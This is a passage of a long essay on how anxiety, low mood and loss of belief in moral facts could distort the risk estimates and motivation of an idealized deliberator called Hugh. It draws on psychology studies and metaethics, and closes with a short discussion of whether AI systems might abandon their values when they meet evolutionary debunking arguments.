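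Choosing Hugh is also harder when fear is a fitting response to the risk. A designer who rejects every candidate who seems worried may be rejecting those who think the risk is high, and could end up copying a man who is calm because he expects nothing to go wrong. It would be safer to also ask candidates for their estimates of the risk and check that the screening hasn't removed everyone at one end of the range.

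### What seems to help

Greenberg's team asked people what had helped them most. Those who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends or family were especially likely to name it. When asked to advise someone new to the work, many recommended a sustainable pace, friends outside the field, and getting help at the first sign of bad sleep or low motivation. This advice is sensible, but people who felt better might have recovered anyway, and anyone who had given up on therapy and left the field was less likely to answer.

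Greenberg recommends some methods that have better evidence in other settings. In behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, patients schedule activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and then compare the prediction with their experience. They usually enjoy the activities more than they expected, and they can do this without first deciding whether anything matters. For people who can't stop reading the news, Greenberg suggests choosing a few trusted sources and checking them at set times. He subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day.

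He also recommends acceptance, by which he means no longer fighting the thought that the worst could happen, while still working to prevent it. His model is a patient who is probably dying, admits it, and still does everything that might improve the odds. Breitbart's trial with cancer patients is probably the closest test of such an approach, because those patients also had good reason to be afraid. The therapy helped with depression but not anxiety, which may be about as much as anyone can expect while the danger remains.

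Several support schemes already exist. 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* recommends the Mental Health Navigator, which helps effective altruists find treatment and information. The charity Rethink Wellbeing runs free groups in which peers guide one another through cognitive behavioural therapy, and it planned to prioritize AI safety in its late 2026 groups. Its operations lead said that earlier participants seemed to gain four to eight hours of productive work a week. This estimate comes from the organization that runs the groups, and those participants were ambitious altruists in general rather than AI safety workers specifically.

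It isn't clear whether the field needs more therapists. One AI safety worker who had looked for one didn't find the existing lists very useful. A coach replied that one directory already had 80 providers, and that only about a dozen people from the community had approached the coach outside conferences in nearly five years. People who feel guilty about taking a weekend off may also feel guilty about taking time for therapy.

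Someone from another safety-critical industry suggested regular meetings as a remedy. In that industry, people responsible for similar hazards at different companies met to work through the technical problems. The meetings weren't intended as emotional support, but this person found that they provided it, because it was a relief not to be handling a dangerous problem alone. Hugh would not get that kind of company from copies of himself, however many he consulted.

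## How anxiety and low mood change estimates of catastrophe

A researcher who is frightened of AI may be right about the danger, but it is still a problem if she would have given a much lower number after a good night's sleep, as copy C would have done in the extinction tree. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested whether mood changes people's estimates of risk, mostly with everyday risks such as accidents, illness and crime. Frightened and unhappy people tend to rate bad events as more likely. The average effect is modest but can be enough to change a decision.

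### One sad story

In 1983, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read short newspaper-style stories and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. For some readers, one of the stories described a single person's death in detail, such as from leukaemia or in a fire. These readers gave higher estimates than people who had read only neutral stories, even though one death is almost no evidence of how many people die that way nationally.

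Johnson and Tversky found that a story about a fire raised readers' estimates of many risks, including ones unrelated to the story. They had expected estimates of deaths by fire to rise the most, but this did not happen. A sad story in which nobody died also raised the estimates, and a happy story lowered them by a similar amount. So if copy A prepared for its question about nuclear war by reading survivors' accounts of Hiroshima, it might also raise its estimate of how likely a war is, even though the accounts contain no evidence of that likelihood.

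That same year, Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews compared anxious patients, depressed patients and people who were neither. The anxious patients rated bad events as more likely than the healthy group did, especially when the events would happen to them, and the depressed patients answered in much the same way. *Attentional Control and Estimation of the Probability of Positive and Negative Events* calls this tendency "probability bias" and cites later studies that found it in anxious adults and children outside clinics. Some of it may not be bias, because a person with severe anxiety may well be more likely than average to lose a job or a partner.

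Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, asked students to rate the chance of various events a month before an exam and again the day before. Students whose anxiety rose more also raised their estimated chance of failing more. This is better evidence because it compares people with their earlier selves, but a student who studied too little that month has good reason both to feel anxious and to expect to fail.

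### Fear and anger

In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that not all unpleasant feelings make people pessimistic. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and accepted gambles, much as happy people did. The pattern appeared both in people who were fearful or angry by temperament and in people the experimenters had made afraid or angry.

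Lerner and Keltner explain this with "appraisals", the quick judgments about a situation that come with an emotion. A frightened person feels unsure what will happen and unable to control it, while an angry person feels sure of what happened and able to do something about it. These feelings carry over to their next judgment, even if it is about something unrelated.

Lerner and her colleagues tested this on a real danger after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports that a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 answered questions at home that November. After making some of them afraid and others angry, the researchers asked them all to judge the probability of five terror-related events over the next 12 months, such as being injured in an attack, and of three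 routine risks, such as being the victim of some other violent crime. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

Angry people's lower estimates were closer to the truth, but that doesn't mean they reasoned better, because when everyone's estimates start out too high, anything that lowers them will look like good judgment. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that respondents, on average, gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by an attack and gave the average American a 48% chance. Since the sample represented the country, the two numbers should have been about the same. Both were also far too high. Even if an attack as deadly as September 11 had happened every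 month for a year, the attacks would have killed about 1 American in 8,000.

A year later, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) revisited the question with a national sample in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*. Fear again raised estimates and anger lowered them. People's views had also changed in line with their experiences in the meantime, but they tended to remember their old estimates as closer to their new ones than they had been. Hugh might likewise sincerely deny that a bad month had changed his mind, so a designer should keep his earlier answers rather than rely on his memory of them.

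The claim about anger has since become less secure. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies online with 780 Americans. They measured temperament and didn't try to make anyone afraid or angry. Participants compared their own chances of various events with other people's. Fearful people were less optimistic overall, as expected. Angry people were more optimistic about good events, such as marrying someone wealthy, once the analysis adjusted for fear and happiness. But both fearful and angry people were more pessimistic about bad events, such as cancer or a car accident (fear and anger correlated with optimism at −0.36 and −0.28, respectively).

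Lu and colleagues also tested the explanation by adding hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, supposedly comes with uncertainty and a lack of control. If appraisals drive the effect, hopeful people should have been pessimistic about events with ambiguous outcomes. Instead, they were optimistic, with a correlation of 0.43. Chris Chambers, who handled the peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework in explaining links between emotion* (2024). That summary seems right, but the part that failed is the one relevant to estimating catastrophes.

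The target of the anger may explain some of the conflict. Ferrer and Ellis pooled eight experiments with 5,336 people in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions on risk* (2021). Anger about something unrelated lowered people's estimates of a risk, whereas anger about the threat itself raised them. In general, emotions about the threat also had larger effects than unrelated emotions did. If Hugh were furious with AI companies, he would probably give a higher estimate of the risk from AI. Most experiments in this field, including Johnson and Tversky's, use unrelated emotions, so they may understate how much dread of extinction changes people's estimates of its likelihood.

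### How large the effect is

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples and 9,544 people. Fear and anxiety were associated with higher estimates of risk and more cautious choices, with an average correlation of 0.22. The average was 0.16 in samples where experimenters frightened people, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the frightened and comparison groups. It was 0.30 in samples that compared clinically anxious people with others. Results were about the same for estimates of likelihood as for gambling.

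The results varied a great deal, and Wake and colleagues couldn't explain most of the variation. The gap between frightened and angry people was smaller than the gap between frightened people and people in a neutral mood (0.20 against 0.29), but if anger makes people bolder, it should be larger. The studies behind the two averages differ in other ways too, however. Marini (2022), who combined 24 articles on risky choices, found that sadness and fear both make people only slightly more cautious.

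Fear may also affect only some parts of an estimate. In *What's the Risk?*, a survey of 630 people about spiders, snakes and everyday fears, Hengen and Alpers (2019) found that fearful people didn't think they were more likely to meet the thing they feared, but did expect the encounter to go worse. If the same is true of AI, a frightened Hugh might estimate sensibly how soon AI systems could run the economy without people, but overestimate how badly people would fare afterwards. Unfortunately, there is far less evidence for checking the second estimate.

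Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether anxiety and low mood raise people's estimates of danger or result from them. *The relationship between risk perceptions and negative emotions in the COVID-19*, a meta-analysis, confirms that people who saw more danger in the virus felt worse. But anyone who learns that a virus is dangerous will probably feel worse, even if their mood has no effect on their estimates.

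### Where the higher number comes from

Johnson and Tversky's result fits an idea that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the same year. When a question is hard, people partly answer it by noticing how they feel, often without asking where the feeling came from. Schwarz and Clore phoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, except when the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. The weather effect may not be real, since Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later found no reliable sign of it in data from about a million Americans.

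If the idea is right anyway, an easy precaution is to ask Hugh what mood he is in, and why, before he gives an estimate. If he slept badly or had an argument at breakfast, he can discount the feeling. This won't help much if he is upset about extinction, because then his mood is about the question itself, and he can't easily tell how much of it the evidence justifies.

Another explanation is that low mood makes bad examples easier to recall, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A simple version of this doesn't fit Johnson and Tversky's findings, since a story about a fire should have made fires especially easy to think of and so raised estimates for fires the most. But memory probably contributes, because Leigh and colleagues' London pupils thought of more bad events in their futures after practising abstract thinking, even though they hadn't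 become sadder.

Low mood can also make good possibilities harder to think of. Andrew MacLeod and Angela Byrne found in 1996 that anxious people came up with more bad things that might happen to them, and that people who were both anxious and depressed also came up with fewer good ones. If Hugh were depressed, he might describe the routes to extinction fairly and still overestimate its probability, because he couldn't think of many ways people might notice the danger and stop it.

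### A catastrophe one step at a time

Some obsessive fears start from something trivial and reach a disaster through a series of small steps. For example, a woman who drops a glass in a park and picks up the pieces may worry that she missed one, that a child will fall on it, and that the cut will become infected and kill the child. In *Obsessive-compulsive-like reasoning makes an unlikely catastrophe more credible* (2011), Giele and colleagues had people reason like this from a neutral situation to an unlikely catastrophe, which made the catastrophe seem more credible.

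Adding steps to a predicted chain of events should usually lower the estimate of its probability. If a chain has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the one before, every step looks likely, but the chance of the whole chain is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Even experts can rate a chain as more likely than one of its steps. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States was to suspend diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, though the combined scenario can't happen without the suspension.

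Arguments about AI catastrophe often have many steps, and a deliberator would spend much of the day working through them. An increase in Hugh's estimate may still be partly justified, because someone who can't imagine how a computer program could hurt anybody learns something from a plausible account of how it might. Yudkowsky has also warned that estimates can end up far too low when a person splits an event into many steps, hesitates to put any of them near 100%, forgets the other routes to the same outcome, and multiplies the probabilities together.

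A designer could ask Hugh to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. If his estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls by about as much as the first story raised it, he was mostly responding to the detail.

### Whether sad people see more clearly

So far, the comparison has assumed that calm people give better estimates. There is a well-known argument that they don't. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to work out how much control they had over a green light. On each trial a student either pressed a button or didn't, and the light either came on or stayed off. The true amount of control was

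P(light comes on if you press) − P(light comes on if you don't).

If a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not you press a button, you have no control over it. Depressed students in Alloy and Abramson's experiments were generally right about this. Students who weren't depressed thought they had some control when the light came on often, or when it won them money. The paper's subtitle was "Sadder but Wiser?", and the idea that mildly depressed people see the world more accurately became known as depressive realism.

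Depressive realism, the idea that depressed people judge some things more accurately, might be a reason to make Hugh slightly gloomy if it held in general, but the evidence for it is weak. A person who believes that nothing they do makes a difference will be right whenever nothing does, even if their judgment is poor. The measured effect has also shrunk. Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with 7,305 people in 2012 and found an overall difference of just 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups were too optimistic, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and non-depressed people by 0.29. The effect was also more likely to appear in studies that had no objective standard of accuracy, which is a reason for caution in applying it to estimates of extinction.

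For a 2022 paper called *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the button task with 246 people online and 134 students. Depression didn't make people more accurate in either group. In the online group, people with more symptoms overestimated their control slightly more than the others did.

Research on how people respond to good and bad news supports the argument better. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chance of suffering various misfortunes, told them the average rate for people like them, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad. Depressed patients didn't show this imbalance, and neither did healthy people under threat. In a 2018 study, Neil Garrett and colleagues found that students expecting to give a speech, and firefighters on duty, took in bad news about as readily as good.

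A mildly anxious Hugh might respond more evenly to an alarming report than a relaxed Hugh would. Punit Shah and colleagues have argued that the original imbalance is partly a statistical artefact, because the method can make a rational person look optimistic. Even if the imbalance is real, someone can respond evenly to news and still have started from an estimate that is much too high.

If calm people are a little too optimistic, Hugh's calm answers will be too, which makes them an imperfect standard of reliability. That is a reason to check them against evidence, but not to prefer the estimates he gives when he is miserable.

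### A fixed shift in log-odds

It matters how a given amount of distress affects different probabilities. It can't simply add ten percentage points, because then an estimate of 95% would become 105%. A more natural assumption is that it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, where

log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose that people's estimates of some risk have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds (an invented figure). In Wake and colleagues' review, frightening people had an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, which would add about 0.65 to the log-odds. Adding 0.69 would double the odds, so 0.69 is a convenient size for the shift.

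| Calm estimate | Log-odds when calm | Log-odds after the shift | Distressed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −3.90 | 2.0% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.50 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 66.7% |

In percentage points, the 50% estimate moves most. As a proportion of the original estimate, the 1% estimate moves most, since it nearly doubles.

Now suppose that Hugh must decide whether to recommend a pause in AI development. A pause would reduce value by 15 units and is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would reduce it by 100, so it is worth recommending if the risk is above 15%. Distress changes his decision only if his calm estimate is between about 8% and 15%. At 10%, for example, he recommends a pause that he would have rejected when calm. His decision stays the same if his calm estimate is 1% or 50%.

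The mistake is less costly than it may seem. At a true risk of 10%, going without a pause costs 10 units on average, so an unnecessary pause wastes 5. At 14% it would waste only 1. A shift this small can only reverse decisions that were fairly close, although "fairly close" can still involve a lot of lives if 100 units stands for everyone. Numbness could be just as costly in the other direction. If it halved the odds, a calm estimate of 20% would become 11%, and Hugh would let the danger go ahead at an average cost of 20 units to save 15. (With unlimited stakes the threshold would be zero, so no shift of this kind could change the decision.)

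The shift does more damage when an estimate has several parts. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied six conditional probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If a distressed person doubled the odds at each of the six steps, the product would be about 18%. The overall odds would nearly quadruple and the result would be above the threshold for a pause, though no single step would move by more than about 17 percentage points. Someone who reviewed the steps one at a time might find nothing obviously wrong with any of them.

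The meta-analysis's figure of 0.69 is an average over people and situations that varied widely, so a designer who subtracted it from everyone's estimates would overcorrect those who hadn't been affected. It would be better to measure the shift in Hugh's own estimates, by asking him similar questions on good days and bad ones, and subtract that.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have tested whether worsening people's mood raises their estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe or makes their forecasts less accurate. The evidence here comes from more ordinary risks, and applying it to extinction assumes that mood affects those estimates in the same way.

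Comparisons between groups don't isolate the effect of anxiety on estimates of catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for forecasters with excellent track records was 0.38%. The specialists may have been more anxious, but people who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to specialize in it.

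Surveying only people inside the field wouldn't solve this problem, and could reverse the result. Suppose that 1,000 people have read about AI risk. Half are anxious by temperament and half think the risk is high, and the two are unrelated, so there are 250 people in each of the four combinations. Everyone who is anxious or thinks the risk is high takes a job in the field, and the 250 who are neither do something else. Among the anxious people in the field, half think the risk is high. Among the calm ones, all of them do. A survey of the field would find that calm people give higher estimates of the risk, though temperament had no effect on anybody's estimate. Burnout could add to the distortion if the people most likely to leave were both anxious and convinced that the risk is high. Believing in the danger also makes people anxious, which would push the correlation the other way. A correlation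 of any size, positive or negative, could therefore appear even if mood had no effect on estimates.

An experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to watch a frightening or a dull film, then ask them about events that will be settled within a few months. They should compare the forecasts directly rather than rely only on accuracy scores. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For events that happen 10% of the time, a forecaster who says 10% averages 0.090, and one who says 18.2% averages about 0.097. Researchers would need roughly 400 independent questions to have a good chance of detecting that gap, even though the same shift was enough to reverse Hugh's decision about the pause.

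Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no base rate to check an estimate against, and nobody would survive to be rewarded for a correct prediction. Accuracy on shorter-term questions may not be much of a guide either. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's early questions, it found no clear relation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. An experiment could therefore show that fear raises Hugh's estimate from 5% to 10%, but not which figure is closer to the truth. If his forecasts about next month also got worse on frightened days, that would be some reason to use the 5%.

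## What happens to motivation when people stop believing in moral facts

Fear may double Hugh's estimate of a catastrophe, but he would still want to get the estimate right. A conclusion about ethics could take that wish away. Suppose he spends a day considering whether anything is right or wrong, decides that nothing is, and then turns to a question about how to protect future generations. He may see no reason to put effort into it or to answer honestly. Like Carla, he might feel well, so a designer might not notice the change.

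The designer couldn't simply treat the conclusion as a symptom either, because moral anti-realism has serious arguments behind it and Hugh could accept it when healthy. If he would have reached the same conclusion when calm and well, his answer about ethics counts as reliable.

### What different anti-realists deny

Subjectivists think that whether something is good depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging it. If someone hates cruelty, then on this view her hatred makes cruelty bad by her standards. Learning that subjectivism is true gives her no reason to hate it less.

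Constructivists think that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual moral attitudes. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of reflecting with full information until the attitudes fit together. This sounds a lot like the idealized reflection in Christiano's schemes, so a constructivist Hugh might take his job very seriously. But if moral facts depend on attitudes, and a hard week has dulled Hugh's attitudes, he can't point to independent facts to show that he is now missing something. A constructivist would presumably say that numbness spoils the procedure, but would then have to decide which other moods do too.

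Error theorists go further. Elliott and Isserow (2021), in *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, describe them as holding that moral claims are meant to state facts but systematically fail to, as claims about witches do. Most error theorists apply this only to morality, which leaves a person plenty of other reasons to act, such as liking their friends. More extreme error theorists hold that nothing is good or bad in any way, and that nobody has a reason to do, want or feel anything. Philosophers often call this view nihilism. It is the main threat to Hugh's motivation because it leaves him no other reasons to act.

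### The guest who read Camus

The philosopher R. M. Hare once had a young Swiss guest who read Camus and despaired because he had concluded that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. Hare said that it expresses somebody's concern, so one can always ask whose. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account the crisis was over.

Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* retells the story and adds Derek Parfit's observation that Hare never tried to remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter. Hare's own theory did not allow for facts of this kind.

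Parfit thought that if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to do, then nothing matters. According to Australian Book Review's *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2018), he believed that whether his own life was meaningful depended on such truths. Peter Singer collected replies from Parfit's critics in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016). One of them, Mark Schroeder, complained in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?* that Parfit kept telling other philosophers they didn't understand or believe their own views.

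In reply to Derek Parfit, Sharon Street argues that nothing matters independently of the attitudes of creatures who value things, but she denies that this is a loss. Things matter because someone cares about them, and she doesn't think people should wait for proof of some further fact before caring. Richard Joyce is a moral error theorist, meaning he believes moral claims are false, but he thinks people can keep using them as a useful fiction. A person might refuse to steal "because it's wrong" as they would follow the rules of a game, because living that way tends to go better.

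Kahane answers Joyce well by pointing out that a fiction can be useful only if something is worth having, which the extreme error theorist denies. Joyce's proposal could help Hugh if he had given up only on morality, but not if he had given up on value altogether.

Street's reply is stronger, but it assumes that people go on caring. Hugh could agree with all of it and find that he no longer cares. None of these arguments can settle whether that would happen, because it is a question about psychology.

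### Whether people would carry on

Kahane thinks despair over nihilism is a muddle. Like Nagel on the absurd, he points out that if nothing matters, it can't be bad that nothing matters. But he also thinks philosophers have been complacent in assuming that people would carry on as before. Applied to Hugh, his argument goes like this:

1. Hugh comes to believe that nothing matters.
2. He stops believing that suffering matters, just as someone who learns that there are no witches stops believing that Sarah Goode was one.
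3. People tend to care about what they believe is worth caring about, so his concern about suffering weakens or disappears.

Jonas Olson, another error theorist, disputes the second step. He thinks a person can reject moral beliefs while doing philosophy and still have them when someone in front of them is in trouble. That seems true of many philosophers, but it may not help Hugh, who does philosophy all day.

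The third step is weaker. Parents' love for their children doesn't seem to come from concluding that the children have objective value, and people keep liking a song without thinking that everyone should. Kahane mentions rare neurological patients who believe that nothing matters and stop deliberating, although they can still think clearly. Those patients show that this state is possible, but brain damage could easily cause both the belief and the indifference.

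Concern can also fade in another way. WashU's *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* describes a book in which Allan Hazlett argues that desires are a kind of evaluation and can be irrational. If he is right, it seems irrational for someone who thinks nothing matters to care about anything. Someone proud of following arguments wherever they lead might then try to stop caring, and a designer would probably pick a Hugh with that trait.

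Bart Streumer offers some reassurance, because he thinks nobody can believe the extreme theory. The theory implies that there are no reasons for belief, and he argues that people can't believe something while thinking they have no reason to. Kahane replies that reasons for belief might survive even if reasons for action don't. People can also believe in God while admitting that their reasons don't support that belief, and Hugh could fail to notice that the theory undermines his reasons for believing it. Kahane thinks a strong suspicion that the theory is true may be enough to weaken concern, in which case Streumer's argument wouldn't help much.

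Kahane ends with something like Pascal's wager. Believing nihilism could be a disaster if it is false, but does no harm if it is true, because then nothing is harmful. So we have a practical reason not to believe it, and even a reason not to find out whether it is true. That is awkward advice for a deliberator whose job is to find out. A designer might do well to follow it by never sending Hugh the question, though Hugh might well run into it while working on another one.

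### An envelope inside Mount Everest

Joe Carlsmith has a thought experiment about who would stop caring if they stopped believing in moral facts. He imagines a robot built to follow a ranking of possible worlds, which is supposed to be in an envelope, inside a platinum chest, somewhere in the middle of Mount Everest. The robot studies geology and history, digs a great deal, and slowly realizes that there probably isn't an envelope.

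It doesn't decide to follow its own wishes instead, because it considers only what the envelope says. Its reasoning might break down, or it might ignore the worlds without an envelope, since no action ranks higher than another there, and devote itself to the tiny chance that the chest is hidden in an extra dimension.

Carlsmith has met philosophers who treat nihilism this way. They think it is quite likely true but act only on the possibility that it is false. This keeps them working, but like Rodriguez's habit of planning only for worlds where effort helps, it could distort a person's answers to other questions. Suppose Hugh thinks there is a 10% chance that independent moral facts exist, and that half of that chance involves a god who lays them down. If he ignored the possibility of nihilism, he would advise people as though the probability of such a god were 50% instead of 5%.

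Carlsmith doubts that he is like the robot. He imagines learning for certain that there are no moral facts beyond the natural world, then finding a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. The deer wants to get free, he wants it to be free, and he frees it without seeing any error message. This scenario is less extreme than nihilism because it removes only one kind of moral fact, but he suspects the same would hold for nihilism. He accepts that others may react differently, depending on their psychology.

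Elliott and Isserow also expect ordinary people to keep helping others. They imagine Alice, who isn't a philosopher, deciding whether to help someone with a sofa. She has plenty of motives besides duty, such as sympathy and wanting people to like her, so she would help even if she stopped believing in morality. She would lose only the warm, fuzzy feeling of having done the right thing.

They conclude that she shouldn't ask whether morality is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping is worth 10 to her, including 1 for the feeling, and that she thinks there is a 20% chance that moral nihilism is true. If she never asks, she helps and gets 10. If she asks an oracle that is always right, she has an 80% chance of getting 10 and a 20% chance of getting 9, or 9.8 on average. Curiosity could make asking worthwhile, and they accept that it may for philosophers. They also accept that someone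 whose morality makes crushing demands could be better off without it, so a scrupulous Hugh might find error theory a relief.

The deer and the sofa are easy cases, though. Alice can see the person she is helping, who will thank her. Hugh mostly answers questions about strangers, many of whom won't be born for centuries, and nobody will know if he does it badly. Sympathy and reputation motivate him much less there, so he probably depends more on believing that he ought to care. If losing that belief weakens any of his concerns, his concern for these strangers will probably weaken first.

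### Donations, dice and a mislabelled price

In *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) tested whether thinking about moral facts changes what people do. Near subway stations around Boston, a canvasser asked 138 passers-by to give to a charity for poor children. Before describing the charity, he asked 46 of them to agree that "some things are just morally right or wrong, good or bad", wherever a person comes from. He asked another 45 to agree that culture and upbringing shape morals, so that "there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". The other 47 heard neither question.

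People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups. The anti-realist question made no detectable difference. The canvasser was one of the two researchers and knew the hypothesis, but the researchers report the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know it.

Their online experiment asked 191 people how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice.

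| Question beforehand | Average amount |
|---|---|
| Realist | $9.86 |
| Anti-realist | $7.32 |
| About online studies | $6.17 |

The anti-realist question again didn't reduce giving. If these results are right, reminding people of moral facts makes them more generous than usual, but this doesn't show that doubt makes them less generous.

In a 2013 study by Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak, people who read a relativist defence of a controversial cultural practice were more likely to cheat at a die-rolling game than people who read an absolutist argument. In a second experiment, people who had read a relativist definition of morality were more willing to take advantage of a shop's mistake. But reading a text that excuses a disturbing custom may encourage people to make excuses, whatever they conclude about moral facts. Relativism also differs from error theory, since most relativists think a culture's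 rules do bind its members.

There don't seem to be any large independent replications of either paper. The closest is an undergraduate thesis, O'Boyle (2018), *Moral Relativism, Religion, Darwinism, and Unethical Behavior*, in which about 250 people read about 50 words on God, evolution or the definition of a planet. They then answered Rai and Holyoak's question about whether they would buy a $4 item mispriced at 4 cents. The groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Their levels of relativism didn't differ either, so the thesis can't show whether a change in relativism would have affected the answers.

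Similar experiments have replicated poorly. Young and Durwin cite a well-known 2008 result in which people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. *Do Moral Reminders Reduce Cheating?* (Verschuere, 2018) reports an attempt to repeat it. Nineteen laboratories tested 4,674 people and couldn't reproduce the effect (Medical Xpress, *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes*, 2018). People who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles after the moral reminder, whereas the original study found 1.45 fewer.

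Belief in free will is an even closer parallel. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had 30 students read one of two passages, and those whose passage denied free will cheated more on an arithmetic test. Most later attempts to repeat this failed. In 2022, Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments that had tried to change people's belief in free will. The texts weakened the belief a little, but after correcting for publication bias, the researchers found no good evidence that this changed how people behaved. It is reasonable to expect similar results from a sentence about moral facts.

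A leading question also doesn't change anyone's mind. All but one of the Boston passers-by agreed with whichever statement they heard, and 195 of the 200 people who began the online study agreed with theirs. Many would presumably have agreed with the opposite statement a minute later. Young and Durwin expect the effect to disappear if people see both views and can choose between them, as they do when they deliberate.

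### People who changed their minds

Philosophers who have thought about moral facts for years are a better comparison for Hugh. Young and Durwin mention a suggestion, based on work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, that ethicists' views on the nature of morality don't affect how they behave. And according to the essay *Realism and Rationality*, members of the rationalist community, an online movement that has long worried about AI, quite often call themselves anti-realists. Many of them have still devoted their careers to trying to save the world.

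Peter Singer argued for giving to the global poor and for sparing animals long before he became a moral realist, partly under Parfit's influence, and he continued to do so afterwards. Joel Marks, by contrast, had defended a Kantian view of morality for years before he decided, with some shock, that there was no such thing as right and wrong. He wrote in 2011 that he still wanted to end the mistreatment of animals as much as ever, and that he now tried to win people over by describing what happens to the animals instead of telling them it was wrong.

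Mackie, who made error theory famous, was less optimistic. He thought losing belief in objective values could cause "a decay of subjective concern and sense of purpose", at least for a while. Kahane also recalls Maria von Herbert, an eighteenth-century follower of Kant who came to feel that everything was empty and later killed herself. She had written to Kant after losing a friend's love over a confession, so grief may have come before the philosophy. Depression can make a person feel that nothing matters, and from the outside this is hard to distinguish from depression caused by deciding that nothing matters.

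These cases slightly favour Carlsmith over Kahane. Philosophers who stopped caring probably also stopped publishing, so they are likely to be missing here. Most of the people described also stopped believing only in morality, or only in its independence from human attitudes, and still had friends, careers and causes that could help them through a bad month.

A proper test would follow people through a real change of view. A similar approach has worked for a more ordinary moral question. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer randomly assigned students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. In the meat group, the share of campus food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the charity group's share didn't change. Researchers could do the same with a unit on error theory, then check after a term whether the students who accepted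 it gave less to charity, worked less hard or cheated more.

### Arguments from evolution as a test

Dale and Saad think that designers of AI systems should take evolutionary debunking arguments seriously, whether or not they are sound. According to these arguments, we have no good grounds for thinking our moral values are correct, because they were shaped by natural selection, which favours survival and reproduction over moral truth. Similarly, if you believed that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learned that someone had given you a pill that causes this belief, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have good grounds for it. Street used an argument like this against the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on us.

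Dale and Saad call such arguments "rich test cases" for alignment. A system that drops its values when it meets one will probably drop them for other reasons too. A system trained to behave well might read about evolution and ethics once it is in use and change its aims. Keeping the arguments away from it won't work for long if it is clever and has internet access. Training it to ignore them all would also be a mistake, since some may correct real prejudices, for example against outsiders or other species. But if it accepted every one, anybody with a plausible story about our ancestors could change its values.

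They would rather have a system that changes its values too little than too much, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response won't make a dangerous system safe. This is persuasive for a system that acts in the world, but less so for Hugh, because a deliberator who can't be moved by an argument isn't deliberating. One compromise would be to let him report honestly how likely he thinks error theory is, while people outside the process decide whether anything should change.

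Dale and Saad doubt that splitting the work among copies would solve the problem. One copy could easily check whether a debunking argument is logically valid, but the hard part mixes ethics, evolution and the theory of knowledge, and nobody knows how to divide it into independent pieces. More copies might just find more red herrings.

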